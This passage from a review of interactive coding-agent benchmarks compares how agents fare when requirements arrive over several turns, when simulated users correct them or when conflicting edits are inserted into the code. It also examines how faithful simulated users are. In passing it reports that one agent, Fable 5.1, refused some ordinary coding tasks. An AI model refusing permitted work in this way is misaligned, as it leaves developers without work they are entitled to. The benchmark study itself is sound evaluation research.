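Claude Fable 5.1 leads after one turn. Claude Opus 5 leads from the second turn, but GPT-6-Astra has overtaken it by the eighth. The best agent therefore depends on how many times a developer is willing to reply. The average score favours Opus 5 because it rewards speed, but someone who cares only whether the bug is eventually fixed would use the turn 8 column instead.

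The first-turn figures look lower than they should because the 22 two-issue tasks can't be solved in one turn, which limits the highest possible result to 50 out of 72, or 69.4%. Fable 5.1 solved 23 of those 50 tasks, or 46%, and GPT-6-Astra solved nine, or 18%. Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, which count as failures.

The evidence that the leader changes is weaker than the evidence that the gaps change in size. Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6-Astra by 14 tasks on the first turn, but GPT-6-Astra leads by only four at the end. Wu and colleagues found statistically significant differences in five of the 55 pairs of agents on the first turn and in five at the end. Differences in average score were significant for 17 pairs, because that score also takes into account when each success came.

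### Splitting a task and hiding its purpose

A conversation can make a task harder because the requirements arrive in pieces or because the user states them vaguely. Two other benchmarks help separate these effects.

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) describes SWE-TaskFlow, a method for turning existing tasks into sequences of messages. The method can also insert questions about the code, which patch benchmarks lack. In the main experiment, a language model split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages, keeping every requirement. The agent received the messages in a fixed order, regardless of what it had done in between. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change the resolve rate across four models.

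*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated user who starts with an incomplete request, inspects the agent's work and reveals requirements over several messages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.7% on 75 tasks in this form, compared with 50.7% when the same tasks were fully described at the start. GPT-5.5 scored 24.7%, compared with 48.0%.

These results suggest that spreading clear requirements over several messages does little harm, and that agents struggle more when they first have to discover what the user wants. The comparison is loose because the models and most of the tasks differ. The agents in SWE-Interact also had to decide when to stop asking. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user had given all the requirements.

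Agents often failed even when they had received every requirement. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model label the causes of failure in 287 sessions. About a third of the labels identified technical mistakes, and another third identified requirements that the agent had received earlier but never carried out. An agent has less opportunity to lose track of requirements when a single issue states them all.

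### Corrections and edits during a session

SWE-Together measures how much correction an agent needs, as well as whether it succeeds. Its 109 tasks come from 11,260 recorded sessions, in which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, looked for work that they could repeat and grade. A simulated user knows what the original developer wanted and speaks up only when the new agent's work calls for it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of attempts and needed 1.38 corrections per attempt, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17. (A hint counts as a fifth of a correction.)

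Across the seven models tested, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92. Some of this correlation arises because wrong work both lowers the success rate and makes the simulated user complain. The number of corrections is still useful for comparing agents with similar success rates. For instance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 58% of attempts and needed 1.59 corrections.

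Developers also change the code themselves, which a benchmark limited to messages leaves out. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users changed the code in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Baumann and colleagues classify almost exactly the same share of sessions as either collaborative or human-only. In the human-only sessions the agent wrote none of the committed code, so the developer and the agent probably wrote code together in only about a third of sessions.

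The experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 96% of them, a language model prepared a small edit that looked plausible but conflicted with the correct fix. In the other 4%, the simulated user only sent messages. When an agent reached the relevant code, the program inserted the edit, up to three times, along with a message from the simulated user. The average resolve rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth.

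Interruption alone does not explain the loss, because the average changed by only 0.1 points in a control test where the edits inserted for seven of the models agreed with the task. When a conflicting edit turned a success into a failure, the agent had left the user's faulty code in place 63.3% of the time.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the user. A developer who deliberately edits a line may have changed their mind about what the code should do, and an agent that overwrites the edit would be a nuisance. The agent should often ask, but only the fix that the issue originally called for passes the tests. Tan and colleagues present the edits as a stress test and do not estimate how often real developers make edits that break the task, so the 7.7 points do not measure what agents lose in ordinary sessions.

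### How closely simulated users resemble people

Most of these results rely on a language model behaving like a developer. Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies, including *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri and colleagues, warning that simulated users tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another, and can inflate agents' success.

Developers stayed clear and correct about the cause for five messages in a row in only 0.72% of the sessions behind UserSWE. When Wu and colleagues replaced the changing user with one who was always clear and correct, three of four agents scored higher, by 0.020 to 0.076, while the fourth, Kimi K3, scored 0.042 lower. An idealised user therefore tends to make the test easier, but the effect varies by agent.

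In SWE-Interact, the ranking of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed with the model that played the user. GPT-5.5 led by 25.3% to 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, and Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 did. These gaps are only two and five tasks, so chance may have contributed, but a benchmark whose leader can change with the simulated user needs to include results from more than one.

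The simulated users also made mistakes. About 12% of the failure labels in SWE-Interact referred to a requirement that the user never mentioned. In SWE-Together, the simulated users expressed 71% to 74% of what the original developers had asked for. Some of the remaining requests may have been unnecessary because the new agent had already done the work.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that people could barely tell the simulated user from the original developer. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with each, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgements, where guessing would give 50%. The messages therefore look natural, but the simulated user may still make different decisions, such as accepting work that the developer would have sent back.

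*SWE-WhatIf* tested the decisions more directly. The researchers replayed recorded sessions with agents told either to avoid or to repeat the actions the original user had objected to. A faithful simulator should favour the agents that avoid them. Their simulator did so 66.3% of the time, better than chance and the alternatives they tried, but far from reliable.

Simulated users also tend to know more than real developers do. In UserSWE, the simulated developer sees the results of the hidden tests before choosing what to report, and its correct guesses about the cause come from the reference patch. A developer working on an open issue has neither the test results nor the patch, so the success rates on later turns are probably higher than the same agents would reach with a person who is also looking for the cause.

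### Different developers, different sessions

A benchmark modelled on people's behaviour reflects the habits of the people observed. Slinko and colleagues classified 4,782 sessions from users of JetBrains code editors and applied the same method to samples from three public collections. The table shows how often the user sent at least three messages.

| Collection | Sessions with at least three user messages |
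|---|---|
| JetBrains editors | 33% |
| SpecStory | 52% |
| DataClaw | 59% |
| SWE-chat | 70% |

Just over half of the JetBrains sessions had only one message. A benchmark with a single request matches the format of those sessions, even if its requests are too detailed. Longer sessions in SWE-chat consisted largely of planning and requests to run things, while bug fixes and new features were the most common requests in the JetBrains sessions, together making up about 45%.

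The length of a typical request is uncertain. RealSWE's requests average 1,417 characters, a length chosen to match requests in SWE-chat, but first messages in the JetBrains sessions average 31 words, or perhaps 200 characters. Pasted error messages could explain part of the difference. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single pattern of use is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark designers should state which developers a benchmark is meant to represent.

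RealSWE, SWE-Interact and SWE-Together are also not fully independent, because all three draw on SWE-chat. RealSWE rewrites benchmark problems to match the content and style of SWE-chat requests, SWE-Interact bases its simulated user's personality on SWE-chat, and SWE-Together takes 48 of its 109 tasks from it. If the early adopters in SWE-chat are unusually terse or critical, all three benchmarks share that bias.

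### Tasks that still have a known answer

Almost all of these tasks began as issues that had already been fixed or as tasks that someone wrote with a solution. Changing the conversation doesn't change how the tasks were selected, and several of the new benchmarks still contain the flawed tests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A simulated user may even hide a flaw by revealing the exact name that an unfair test requires.

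SWE-Together differs most from this selection because it starts from developer sessions instead of issues. But it kept only 0.97% of the sessions, those with public code, a clear goal and a result that the researchers could check on their own machines. It excluded work that depended on private accounts or running services, and sessions in which the developer had written most of the final change. A language model grades the results against a list of goals. The code from the original sessions passed only 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, cannot be met by a patch alone.

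The simulated users always ask for something that is possible and worth doing. None of them misunderstands the software, reports a bug that does not exist or requests a change that the maintainers would refuse. Tan and colleagues mention one related benchmark, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents leave a repository alone when its code is already correct.
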